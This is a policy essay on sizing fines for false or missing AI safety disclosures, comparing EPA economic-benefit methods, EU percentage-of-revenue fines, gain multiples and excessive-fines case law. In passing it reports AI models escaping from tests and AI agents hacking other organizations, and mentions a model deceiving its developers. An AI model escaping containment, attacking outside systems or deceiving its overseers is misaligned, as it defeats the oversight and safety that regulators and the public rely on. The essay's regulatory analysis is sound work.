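With a $1 million fine, a 25 percent chance of paying and no C, the example firm needs to expect other losses of $799 million. (This assumes that the same event triggers the fine and the other losses. In practice a newspaper could expose a lie that the state never punishes.)

For a company owned by shareholders, $799 million is not much. Landymore puts Anthropic's valuation at its November 2026 share sale at $1.5 trillion, so a fall of about one twentieth of 1 percent would wipe out $799 million. Share prices in this industry move much further than that in a day. The computing company CoreWeave fell by 12 percent when the reports about OpenAI's revenue appeared. If investors punished a false safety report even slightly, the difference between a $1 million fine and a $10 million fine would be irrelevant.

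It is uncertain whether a false or missing safety disclosure would damage a developer's reputation. Two studies by the finance professor Jonathan Karpoff and co-authors estimate reputational loss as the fall in a company's market value when news of misconduct breaks, minus fines, damages and other direct costs. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), written with Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misstating their accounts. It found that the reputational loss was several times larger than all the legal penalties together. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), written with John Lott and Eric Wehrly, found almost no reputational loss for companies that broke environmental laws. Their market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties.

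The usual explanation for the difference is that companies lose reputation with the people they do business with. Investors who learn that a company has falsified its accounts will demand better terms before they invest again. Most neighbors of a polluting factory, however angry, never bought anything from it. A false statement about catastrophic risk could resemble either case. The people most exposed to a biological attack or an escaped model are mostly strangers to the developer, which makes the lie more like pollution. But a bank that gave a model access to its systems because the developer had described strong controls is a customer, and it might well leave if it learned the description was false.

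Customers would have to react more strongly than investors to produce a loss of $799 million. If the example firm had Anthropic's 15 percent margin and could cut its costs in line with its sales, it would have to lose about 11 percent of a year's revenue. If it could not cut its costs at all, it would have to lose only 1.6 percent. The 1.6 percent figure may be more accurate for companies with long computing contracts. Tully found that about 70 percent of the value of Anthropic's infrastructure deals was non-cancellable.

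Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had escaped from tests, and it still carried out the largest initial public offering ever in November. This suggests that investors will tolerate safety failures that a company reports honestly, but it doesn't show how they would treat a company that had concealed one.

Defenders of the low caps can fairly say that these other losses do most of the deterring. The difficulty is that the reactions of investors and customers, like the fine itself, depend on someone discovering the falsehood:

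| Cost | Does it depend on discovery? |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Yes |
| Lawsuits by investors who relied on the false statement | Yes |
| Customers canceling contracts | Yes |
| A fall in the share price | Yes |
| Employees who know about the lie and resign | No, though the public may then learn of it |
| An accident that the skipped evaluation would have prevented | No |
| Lawsuits by people injured in that accident | No, but proof of the lie would make them easier to win |

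Whistleblowers don't fit in the table because they are mainly a way for the state to discover the lie. An employee who reports a false test result raises p, which makes both the fine and the losses that depend on discovery more likely. An audit that compares a transparency report with the underlying data has the same effect.

This makes raising p, the chance of discovery, more valuable than moderately raising the cap. Suppose the example firm would lose another $400 million if its false report were discovered. With a 25 percent chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, its expected cost is about $100 million, half of what it gains. Raising the fine to $10 million adds only $2.25 million to that. Keeping the fine at $1 million but raising the chance of discovery to 50 percent brings the expected cost to $200.5 million, just enough to deter the firm.

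A legislature can't set L, and L is likely to be lowest where the public least understands what a violation means. A false statement about whether a model can deceive its developers may be far more dangerous than a false sales figure and still affect the share price less. The accident at the bottom of the table gives a developer some reason to be careful, but only about the harm it would bear itself. If a disaster would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion, the developer will weigh only the $5 billion. The fine has to make up for the developer's disregard of the harm to others, and it will be too low to do so if the legislature set it on the assumption that the market will punish violations.

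## Taking away the gain, with the EPA as the model

To set a fine that matches the violator's gain, somebody has to estimate that gain. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done this for polluters since 1984. Congress sets a maximum penalty for each day of violation or each vehicle, and EPA staff decide how much to demand within that limit by adding two amounts. The first is the economic benefit, which *Economic Benefit & Using the BEN Model in RCRA Cases* (Smith-Watts, 2021) defines as how much better off a company is for not having complied on time. The second is gravity, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, including any harm to the regulatory program itself. A missing report can therefore carry a substantial gravity amount even if it injured nobody.

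demand = economic benefit + gravity, adjusted for fault, history, cooperation and ability to pay

Most adjustments change only the gravity amount, because EPA policy is that a penalty should at least recover the economic benefit. Staff raise the gravity amount for willful conduct or earlier violations and lower it for cooperation. A company that can't afford the total may pay less.

While EPA was reviewing its penalty method, a commenter proposed that it demand the smaller of the economic benefit and the environmental damage. EPA (2005) rejected this in the notice that concluded the review. Under the proposal, a company that expected to gain more than the damage it caused would have had a reason to break the law, and companies that had paid to comply would have been treated unfairly. The agency added that environmental damage is extremely hard to price.

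EPA's method does not divide the benefit of a violation by the chance of having to pay, so the gravity component has to make up the difference. If B is the benefit and p is the chance of paying, the total penalty deters only if the gravity component is at least B × (1 − p) ÷ p. That is three times the benefit when p is 25 percent, and one ninth of it when p is 90 percent.

### Calculating the benefit

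EPA staff usually calculate the economic benefit with a computer model called BEN. It compares how much the company spent on compliance, and when, with how much it should have spent and when. A company that buys equipment late can invest the money in the meantime, and one that never pays for a required inspection keeps all the money it would have spent, as well as the return on it.

In Smith-Watts's example, a company spends $1.1 million on compliance in year 5 that it should have spent in year 0, and pays its penalty in year 7. NEWMOA (2021), an association of state waste officials, gives the cost in year 0 as $1 million, the difference being inflation. If the company's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, the calculation, before tax, is as follows:

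| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of complying on time, in year 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Value in year 0 of spending $1.1 million in year 5 (1.1 million ÷ 1.10^5) | $683,000 |
| Benefit in year 0 | $317,000 |
| Benefit in year 7 (317,000 × 1.10^7) | $618,000 |

BEN also adjusts for taxes. Compliance costs usually reduce a company's tax bill, so avoiding them saves less than their full amount. With a 25 percent tax rate and an immediate deduction, the benefit would fall to about $463,000.

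The result depends heavily on the cost of capital. At 5 percent a year, the benefit before tax would be $194,000, and at 15 percent it would be $1.2 million. By default, BEN uses the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. A fast-growing AI developer and a state could easily disagree about that rate, so a penalty policy should set a default rate and let either side prove that a different rate applies.

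EPA needs only a "reasonable approximation" of the benefit, but it must explain its figure. Smith-Watts recounts that in a 2020 case against VSS International, EPA staff gave the judge only the page of BEN results showing a benefit of $28,159. The judge found this insufficient, although other evidence in the record supported the figure. At a trial or hearing, the agency relies on a financial expert because the other side cannot cross-examine a computer model.

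BEN assumes that the company would have earned the same revenue if it had obeyed the law, which is wrong when the violation let it sell something it could not otherwise have sold. EPA calls the resulting gain an illegal competitive advantage or wrongful profit, and Smith-Watts's examples include selling products without required warnings or regulatory clearance. Releasing an AI model before a promised evaluation is closely similar. EPA asked for comments on building a second model, alongside BEN, to calculate these profits and concluded that no general formula would work. The EPA Science Advisory Board (2005) reviewed the agency's paper on the subject, but staff still have to calculate the profits case by case.

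Suppose the example firm's outside evaluation costs $2 million and the firm runs it a year after release. With 2 percent inflation and a 10 percent cost of capital, a BEN calculation puts the benefit of the delay at about $145,000. The firm gained $200 million from the earlier release, and a statute that defined economic benefit as "delayed or avoided costs" would exclude nearly all of that gain.

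A drafter should also tell the court to consider economic benefit. Many environmental statutes do this, but the main hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), does not mention economic benefit, and EPA relies on its own policies in RCRA cases. California's attorney general could similarly publish a policy for settling SB 53 cases, though a company could argue that its profit is unrelated to the "severity" of a violation.

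### The statutory maximums in 2026

The figures in EPA's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2025) still apply. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using them because the government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 inflation figure. The law requires that month's figure and allows no substitute. An AI statute that raises its cap with inflation should specify what happens if the inflation figure is unavailable.

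| Law | Violation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), section 325(c)(1) | Missing or false toxic release report | $71,545 a day |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Withheld evidence of a chemical's risk | $49,772 a day |
| Clean Air Act, general provision | Most violations at factories and power plants | $124,426 a day |
| Clean Air Act, vehicle provisions | Selling vehicles without valid certification | $59,114 per vehicle |
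| Clean Air Act, vehicle provisions | Selling parts that defeat emission controls | $5,911 per part |

A factory that fails to file one toxic release report under EPCRA can owe more than California's $1 million cap after 14 days. The July FRONTIER Act's daily maximum is about 14 times EPCRA's.

### Three settlements

In 1981 DuPont obtained data showing that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, passed from pregnant workers to their fetuses. The Toxic Substances Control Act required DuPont to tell EPA immediately. EPA learned of the data in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing the company over contaminated drinking water. In 2005 the agency settled that violation and seven others for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million that DuPont would spend on research and school science projects. DuPont's sales that year were about $27 billion, so the penalty equaled less than four hours of sales.

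In the memo *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), EPA's head of enforcement defended the settlement and calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for the 1981 data alone. DuPont had two arguments that could have reduced this sharply.

| Outcome in court | Maximum for the 1981 data |
|---|---|
| EPA wins both arguments | $183.8 million |
| Penalties reach back only five years | $16.6 million |
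| The missing data did not "directly disrupt" EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| DuPont wins both arguments | $553,000 |

The five-year argument matters for AI statutes because a successful lie may stay hidden for more than five years. SB 53's penalty clause sets no time limit for a suit. California's general limit for suits to collect a statutory penalty owed to the state is one year, and a developer could argue that it applies. A penalty clause should set its own limit, starting when the government discovers the violation.

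EPA added nothing for economic benefit in the main part of the settlement. Nakayama wrote that under the agency's existing methods for reporting violations, the benefit was "much less than the penalty." Those methods probably counted little more than the cost of submitting the information. DuPont's more important benefit was being able to use PFOA for 20 years while the agency lacked human evidence that the chemical reached fetuses. An AI developer that conceals a dangerous test result could gain in the same way, and a calculation based on paperwork costs would again put the benefit near zero.

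In 2014, the carmakers Hyundai and Kia settled allegations by EPA and California regulators that they had chosen favorable test results instead of averaging a large number of tests, and so understated the greenhouse gas emissions of about 1.2 million vehicles. The companies paid a $100 million civil penalty. They also gave up emission credits worth more than $200 million that they had claimed based on those results, and agreed to spend about $50 million to prevent further errors. They did not admit the violations.

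This settlement closely follows the logic of EPA's method. Surrendering the credits took away the gain, and the $100 million punished the violation. If the credits were the whole gain, the companies paid 1.5 times what they had gained. Having to pay that much would deter a similar company only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least two-thirds.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In 2017 it agreed to pay a $1.45 billion civil penalty. The cars could not legally have been sold, so the company's gain was its profit on all of them. If they sold for an average of $28,000, they brought in about $16.5 billion, and the penalty was about 9 percent of that. A 9 percent profit margin is plausible for a carmaker, so the penalty may have recovered little more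 than the gain. Volkswagen also paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and set aside up to about $10 billion to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners.

| | Civil penalty | Gain from the violation | Company's worldwide sales | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | $10.25 million | Not measured beyond reporting costs | About $27 billion | 0.04% |
| Hyundai and Kia | $100 million | More than $200 million in credits | More than $100 billion | Less than 0.1% |
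| Volkswagen | $1.45 billion | Profit on 590,000 cars | About $240 billion | 0.6% |

A penalty's share of sales is a poor measure of deterrence, and all of these penalties were tiny by that measure. Hyundai and Kia's penalty was a smaller share of sales than Volkswagen's, yet together with the surrendered credits it clearly exceeded the gain. The statutory maximum is no better a guide. At the $37,500 per vehicle then in force, it was about $45 billion for Hyundai and Kia and $22 billion for Volkswagen, although Volkswagen's conduct was far worse.

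### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Since the mid-1990s, EPA has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that meets nine conditions owes no gravity penalty, according to EPA:

- it found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system;
- it did not find it through monitoring or auditing that the law already required;
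- it told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery;
- it did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway;
- it corrected the violation, usually within 60 days;
- it took steps to prevent a recurrence;
- it had not committed the same or a closely related violation at the same site within three years, or as part of a pattern across several sites within five;
- the violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement;
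- it cooperated with the agency.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75 percent reduction. In either case, the EPA can still collect the economic benefit. The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, so managers can't extend the deadline by avoiding bad news from an engineer.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the government charges violators who confess slightly less than the expected penalty, they will confess, and the government saves the cost of investigating them. The law still deters almost as well, because a company deciding whether to break it expects to pay about the same amount.

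EPA's rule fits this theory surprisingly well. With a gain of $200 million and a 25 percent chance of paying, the example firm faces a deterrent fine of $800 million, made up of $200 million in benefit and $600 million in gravity. If it stays silent, its expected payment is $200 million. If it confesses and EPA's rule applies, it pays only the benefit, which is also $200 million. Confessing becomes cheaper than silence if anything raises the chance of discovery, such as an unhappy engineer who knows about the lie resigning.

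Under a $1 million cap, the same offer has little effect. The firm expects to pay only $250,000 if it stays silent, so a full waiver saves it at most that much, and it might lose customers by confessing. None of the three state penalty clauses mentions self-reporting, but adding a discount would achieve little unless the cap were also raised.

Companies use EPA's Audit Policy, but the violations they disclose tend to be minor. Between 1995 and 2020, roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reported about 545 disclosures a year through EPA's online system, more than half of them under the emergency planning and right-to-know law, which mostly requires reports and notices. Alexander Pfaff and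 Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the typical self-reported violation was minor compared with those that EPA detected itself.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. The discount therefore seems to complement enforcement rather than replace it. These studies can't show how many serious violations companies did not report.

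An earlier EPA program is closer to the AI problem because it concerned withheld safety information. In 1991 the agency invited chemical companies to hand over old studies they should already have reported, and it capped the total penalty. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. DuPont joined the program and signed a settlement under it in 1996, but did not hand over the 1981 data. The program made the later case against DuPont harder to prove. The EPA had repeatedly revised the terms, and the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of which reporting duties the agency had waived. An amnesty for AI developers should state exactly which violations it covers and exclude anything a company knowingly leaves out.

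On December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, then EPA's acting head of enforcement, issued a "compliance first" memo that changed the agency's enforcement policy immediately, according to Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*. Mondaq's *Compliance First* says the memo promotes self-reporting and audits. The Audit Policy's nine conditions and discounts remained in place in 2026. But staff now need senior approval to negotiate for third-party audits in a settlement, and no settlement can include a project like DuPont's research until EPA issues new guidance, according to Holland & Knight (2025). If companies conclude that EPA will pursue fewer violations, they will have less reason to report their own.

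An AI statute would have to adapt the nine conditions. One of them excludes violations found through required audits, so a developer whose Illinois audit turned up a false statement would get no discount. That is reasonable if the auditor would have reported the statement anyway, but a statute could still give a smaller discount for correcting the public document within days. The exclusion for imminent danger could also discourage a company from admitting that it had hidden a dangerous test result, which is when the government most needs to know. The company should still pay a penalty for the lie, but partly reducing the gravity portion of that penalty would give it some reason to come forward.

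### Estimating an AI developer's gain

A missing or false AI disclosure can benefit a developer in several ways, and some are much easier to measure than others.

| Benefit | Can the state measure it? | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided or delayed testing and reporting costs | Yes, fairly precisely | Evaluators' quotes and invoices, staff hours, computing logs |
| Earlier release | Approximately | Launch schedules, sales forecasts, daily revenue for each model, computing costs |
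| Avoided scrutiny | Rarely | Messages and board papers about the expected reaction, contracts that depended on the test result |

BEN's method works well for the avoided costs. If the example firm never pays for the $2 million evaluation and settles three years later, its benefit is about $2.7 million before tax at a 10 percent cost of capital. The benefit from a simple late filing is far smaller. If the firm publishes a transparency report that cost $300,000 to prepare 90 days late, it saves about $5,500. EPA's general policy lets staff ignore benefits below $10,000, so the fine would consist almost entirely of the gravity component.

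To measure the gain from an earlier release, the state has to compare the firm's actual profit with its profit if it had waited. Suppose the new model brings in $900 million in its first four weeks, but customers would have spent $400 million of that on the firm's older models. The extra revenue is $500 million. If serving those customers costs an extra $300 million, the firm gains $200 million, which grows to $266 million by the time it pays the penalty three years later. Counting the full $900 million would overstate the initial gain more than fourfold. If the early launch also won customers who stayed for years, the state would have to decide how much of their later spending to count.

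The parties would probably argue most about what the firm would have done if it had obeyed the law. The firm could say that it would have started the evaluation four weeks earlier and released the model on the same day, so skipping the evaluation saved it only $2 million. The state would answer that by the time managers decided to skip the evaluation, they could obey the law only by delaying the release. A statute could settle this by measuring the delay from the date the firm knew, or should have known, that it would not finish the evaluation in time.

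The firm holds nearly all of these records. State law requires developers to keep the full text of redacted disclosures for five years, but that duty does not cover launch schedules or sales forecasts. A drafter could extend it to the records behind each release decision and let the court accept the state's reasonable estimate of the gain if the firm has destroyed those records.

Avoided scrutiny may be worth more than the other benefits, but it is hard to price. An honest report might have led a customer to cancel or a regulator to open an investigation, and nobody can know what would have happened next. Occasionally the state will have a document that helps, such as a sales manager's warning that a bank would cancel a $30 million contract after seeing the test result. The state could then count the profit on that contract. In most cases, it should account for avoided scrutiny in the gravity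 part of the penalty.

EPA's policy under the Toxic Substances Control Act is a useful starting point for setting that amount. Nakayama explains that staff seek the full daily maximum if the missing information directly disrupted the agency's ability to deal with a serious danger, and generally one thirtieth of that maximum if it did not. They also treat data on humans as more important than data on animals. An AI regulator could charge the full rate for hiding a weapons-test result or a loss of control, and one thirtieth for omitting a list of supported languages.

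## Tying the fine to revenue, spending or gain, and the constitutional limits

Estimating a developer's gain requires records that mostly only the developer holds. A legislature can avoid much of that work by tying the cap to a number companies already calculate, such as revenue. The European Union does this in its AI Act. The act's fines clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, lets the Commission (the EU's executive body) fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the example firm is therefore $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's cap.

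### Percentages of revenue in European law

Under the AI Act, a provider can owe the full 3 percent if it intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request for information or documents. The clause does not mention false statements to the public. If the example firm published a false safety report and never repeated the claim to the Commission, the Commission would have to show that the report broke some other duty in the Act. SB 53's ban on false statements is broader in this respect.

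Other EU rules set a lower percentage for misleading the authorities than for breaking the main rules.

| Law | Misleading information given to the authorities | Breach of the main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Merger Regulation | 1% | 10% |
| Digital Services Act (online platforms) | 1% | 6% |
| AI Act, information given to national authorities | 1% or €7.5 million | 3% or €15 million for most duties |
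| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |

Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the platform rule, and the European Union's *Article 99* (2024) contains the rule for national authorities. A lower percentage for lying than for the breach itself can encourage a company to lie. If an honest answer would reveal that the example firm had broken the platform rules, the firm would risk a fine of up to $3 billion by giving it. Lying would add at most $500 million and might hide the breach. The AI Act's equal percentages reduce this incentive but don't remove it.

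### How the Commission has used its percentages

Facebook received the best-known of these fines. When it bought WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts. The Commission found that automatic matching was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) treats the false statement as two infringements, because Facebook made it in the notification form and again in reply to a request.

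The fine, about $122 million, was 0.44 percent of Facebook's 2016 revenue of about $27.6 billion. The Commission had reduced it because the company cooperated. Even so, it was about 12 times what DuPont, which had similar sales, paid EPA in the PFOA case for not disclosing that a chemical was reaching fetuses, although Facebook's false statement was only about user accounts. The percentage cap probably explains part of the difference, since it let the Commission impose a nine-figure fine without counting days of violation.

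A percentage-based fine also works for a small company. In September 2025 the Commission fined the synthetic-turf company Eurofield and its parent, Unanime Sport, for an incomplete reply in an antitrust investigation. According to Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025), Eurofield's second reply was still incomplete even though the company knew of concerns about the first. A&O Shearman's *EC imposes unprecedented fine for the provision of incomplete information* puts the fine at €172,000, or 0.3 percent of the companies' combined turnover, after a 30 percent reduction for cooperation. Facebook's fine was 640 times larger but was a similar share of its revenue.

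Some other cases more closely resemble AI disclosures. The European Commission fined General Electric €52 million and Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for not fully disclosing products or capabilities still in development, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*. It has also told the investment firm KKR that, in its preliminary view, KKR gave incorrect or misleading information about a 2024 acquisition. Steptoe's *Avoid submitting misleading or incorrect information during a merger review process* notes that these fines have been well below the legal maximum.

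In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Two of the three violations were failures of transparency:

- €45 million for selling "verified" checkmarks that misled users about whether X had confirmed an account's identity;
- €35 million for an advertising archive that the public could not properly search;
- €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

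The Commission never published its reasoning, but a U.S. House committee released the decision in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) discusses the nature, gravity and duration of the violations, which had lasted at least 27 months, and counts the novelty of the law in X's favor. It names several ways X could have profited, such as selling checkmarks, but does not estimate the profit from any of them. It then gives the three amounts with no calculation. A Commission official told Euronews (2025) that the total rested on "proportionality." A company could not use the decision to predict its own fine, whereas EPA has to explain how it estimated a polluter's benefit.

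The Commission used turnover only to check that the fines stayed below the 6 percent cap. X argued that only its European subsidiary's turnover counted. The Commission replied that the provider was the whole group of businesses that Elon Musk ultimately controls. X supplied figures only for its holding company, so the Commission could say only that the group's turnover was probably far higher. The fine was lower than observers had expected and was not based on the revenue of Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). A drafter who wants to count affiliates should let the court estimate their revenue if the company withholds it.

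No AI developer had paid a fine under the AI Act's 3 percent clause by early December 2026. The Commission's power to impose one began on August 2 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. Euronews described this as the first test of the rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, December 6, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

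The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers escapes that happened during testing. But if either company's replies turned out to be incomplete, the Commission could seek a fine for that alone under the clause on misleading information. SB 53 has no equivalent penalty for the evasive subpoena answers that California alleges against OpenAI.

### Spending as the base

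The version of SB 1047 that Governor Newsom vetoed capped its largest penalties for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. If the example firm spent $1 billion on computing power, the caps would be $100 million and $300 million. A fine at the lower cap would take only half of the firm's $200 million gain.

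These percentages applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, so they might not have applied to a false report that hurt nobody.

This base reaches a developer that spends heavily before it sells anything. It is also less sensitive to some accounting choices. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used average market prices for cloud computing to decide which models the bill covered. At market prices, two companies that use the same amount of computing power have the same cost, even if one owns its chips and the other rents them. But the draft relied on the price "as reasonably assessed by the developer," and a penalty clause should not let a company assess the base of its own fine.

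Training cost has other weaknesses. It usually leaves out failed experiments, data and salaries. A company that finds a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would face a lower cap. If a company builds a new model by modifying an old one, the parties would dispute whether to count the cost of both. And when a developer never publishes a safety framework, it is unclear which model's cost to use.

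The July FRONTIER Act uses a broader measure, AI development spending, but only to decide which duties a developer has. A drafter could base the penalty on the same figure, since developers would already have to calculate it. A cap of 1 percent of one year's spending would be $400 million for the example firm. Companies would have a reason to classify development spending as something else, such as the cost of serving customers, and the same computers often do both kinds of work in the same week. If the definition included safety research, a developer that spent more on safety would face a larger fine. The statute could exclude that spending, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety research.

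### Multiples of the gain

Several federal laws cap a penalty at a multiple of what the violator gained. A court can order an insider trader to pay a civil penalty of up to three times the profit made or loss avoided, and securities law also allows penalties for false statements to be based on gain. The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures trading, is a better model for AI disclosures because it bans materially false statements to the regulator. Its maximum penalty is the greater of $140,000 or three times the monetary gain, and the fixed amount rises to $1 million for market manipulation. Both fixed amounts are the original statutory figures, before adjustment for inflation.

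An AI statute could similarly cap the penalty at $1 million or three times the gain, whichever is greater. The cap would stay at California's level for a company that gained nothing and rise to $600 million for the example firm. If the firm had only a 25 percent chance of paying, the multiple would have to be four to deter it.

Facebook's case shows how a gain-based cap can fail. The Commission concluded that it would have approved the WhatsApp purchase even if Facebook had told the truth, because it had already considered what would happen if the company could match accounts. Facebook could therefore have argued that it gained nothing, which would make a cap of three times its gain zero. An AI developer could similarly argue that customers would have bought its model regardless of what was in the safety report. The fixed amount in the federal clauses would then be the effective cap.

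A gain-based clause also has to define gain more broadly than profit, so that it covers companies without sales. Suppose a startup hides a bad test result and raises $2 billion from investors at a valuation of $40 billion, including the new money, when an honest report would have led to a valuation of $30 billion. The startup sold 5 percent of itself instead of 6.7 percent, and at the honest valuation the difference is worth about $500 million to its existing owners.

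### Three companies compared

The choice of base matters most for companies unlike the example firm. Suppose a second developer is a research lab with $20 million in revenue and $5 billion in yearly AI spending, $300 million of which paid for the computing power to train its latest model. It gained nothing measurable from its violation. A third developer is the AI unit of a company with $400 billion in revenue, most of it from advertising and retail. The unit takes in $10 billion, and its AI spending, training cost and gain are the same as the example firm's.

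| Cap | Example firm | Research lab | AI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1.5 billion | About $17.5 million | $12 billion |
| 1% of worldwide revenue | $500 million | $200,000 | $4 billion |
| 10% of training compute cost | $100 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| 1% of yearly AI spending | $400 million | $50 million | $400 million |
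| Three times the gain or $1 million | $600 million | $1 million | $600 million |

A revenue percentage needs a minimum cap like the AI Act's €15 million, because without one the research lab would face a lower cap than under California's clause. But the state penalties would not apply to the lab at all, because it has less than $500 million in revenue. It would not count as large under the July FRONTIER Act either unless its revenue over 36 months exceeded $50 million. One real example of such a lab is Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, which announced that it would sell no product until it had built a superintelligent system. A spending test without a revenue threshold would cover labs like this.

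The AI unit did the same thing as the example firm and gained the same amount, yet its cap under the 3 percent rule is eight times higher. Counting only the unit's revenue would reduce the cap from $12 billion to $300 million. But a large company can often decide which unit records a sale. If it adds an AI model to its office software at no extra charge, the AI unit may record no revenue from the model.

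Even a company that sells only AI has some choice over its revenue figure. If customers pay $10 billion for its models through a cloud provider that keeps $2 billion, the company may be able to record either $10 billion or $8 billion under accounting rules, depending on whether it or the provider controls the service. The 3 percent cap would then be either $300 million or $240 million.

The cap depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. In the X decision, the Commission used turnover from the year before the decision, not the year of the violation. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in one year, so 3 percent of its annualized revenue rose from about $166 million to about $2 billion. A fine based on revenue from the year before the decision could be far too low in a quick case, and a growing company's cap would rise the longer the investigation took. Using revenue from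 the 12 months after the violation would bring the cap closer to what the company stood to gain.

### The case against percentage fines

The main objection to percentage fines is that they take little account of what the company did. A cap of 1 percent of revenue would be $500 million for the example firm, whether it reported a false weapons-test result or a wrong release date. The same percentage also hurts companies with thin profit margins more. A 1 percent fine would take half the annual profit of a retailer that keeps 2 cents of every dollar, but one thirtieth of the profit of a software company that keeps 30 cents.

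Defenders can answer that the percentage is only a maximum. The European record supports them, since Facebook and Eurofield both paid less than half of 1 percent. But a very high maximum also affects settlements. Suppose the example firm thinks it has a 5 percent chance of paying the full $1.5 billion over an ambiguous sentence in its framework. Its expected loss is $75 million, so it might pay $50 million to settle a case it would probably win.

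The European record also weakens the claim that a high percentage cap deters by itself. X's fine was small relative to the revenue of the group the Commission held responsible. Fabbri argues that large platforms probably worry more about revealing how they work than about paying fines of this size. If so, a 3 percent cap combined with unexplained discretion over the size of fines would leave honest companies uncertain and do little to deter dishonest ones.

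Unlike fixed fines, percentage fines grow with the company. A drafter can keep that advantage and make fines less disproportionate by reserving the percentage for knowingly false statements and serious concealment, and setting a fixed cap for late or incomplete paperwork.

### When a fine is excessive

The Eighth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids "excessive fines." The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a failure to disclose. Hosep Bajakajian tried to board an international flight with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, as the law required for amounts above $10,000. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. A federal statute required him to forfeit all of it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that forfeiting the full amount would be unconstitutional because it was grossly disproportional to the gravity of his offense. The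 sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000, about one seventieth of the forfeiture.

An AI developer would rely heavily on United States v. Bajakajian. The Court considered the harm minimal because the government had lost only the information that the cash was leaving the country. A developer whose model hurt nobody could say that the state, too, had lost only information. The state would have two good replies. First, information is the main thing SB 53 requires, so withholding it defeats the law's purpose. Second, the Court noted that Bajakajian was not a money launderer or tax evader, the kind of person the reporting rule mainly targeted, whereas a large frontier developer is the kind of company SB 53 targets.

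In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the Excessive Fines Clause binds the states as well as the federal government. Indiana had seized Tyson Timbs's $42,000 vehicle after he sold a small amount of heroin, an offense with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Court did not decide whether the seizure was excessive. It has also never decided whether the clause protects corporations. State courts have applied it to them, and a drafter should assume it does.

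California's Supreme Court adapted the federal test in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), a case about free cigarettes the company handed out at public events. The court listed four considerations: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay. These considerations lead to very different results for two fines on the example firm.

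| Consideration | $600 million for reporting a skipped evaluation as done | $500 million for sending test results to a committee a day late |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Managers knew the report was false | An oversight |
| Harm and penalty | The firm concealed a serious risk; the fine is three times its gain | Almost no harm |
| Similar statutes | Futures law allows three times the gain | EPA's maximum for a missing toxic release report is $71,545 a day |
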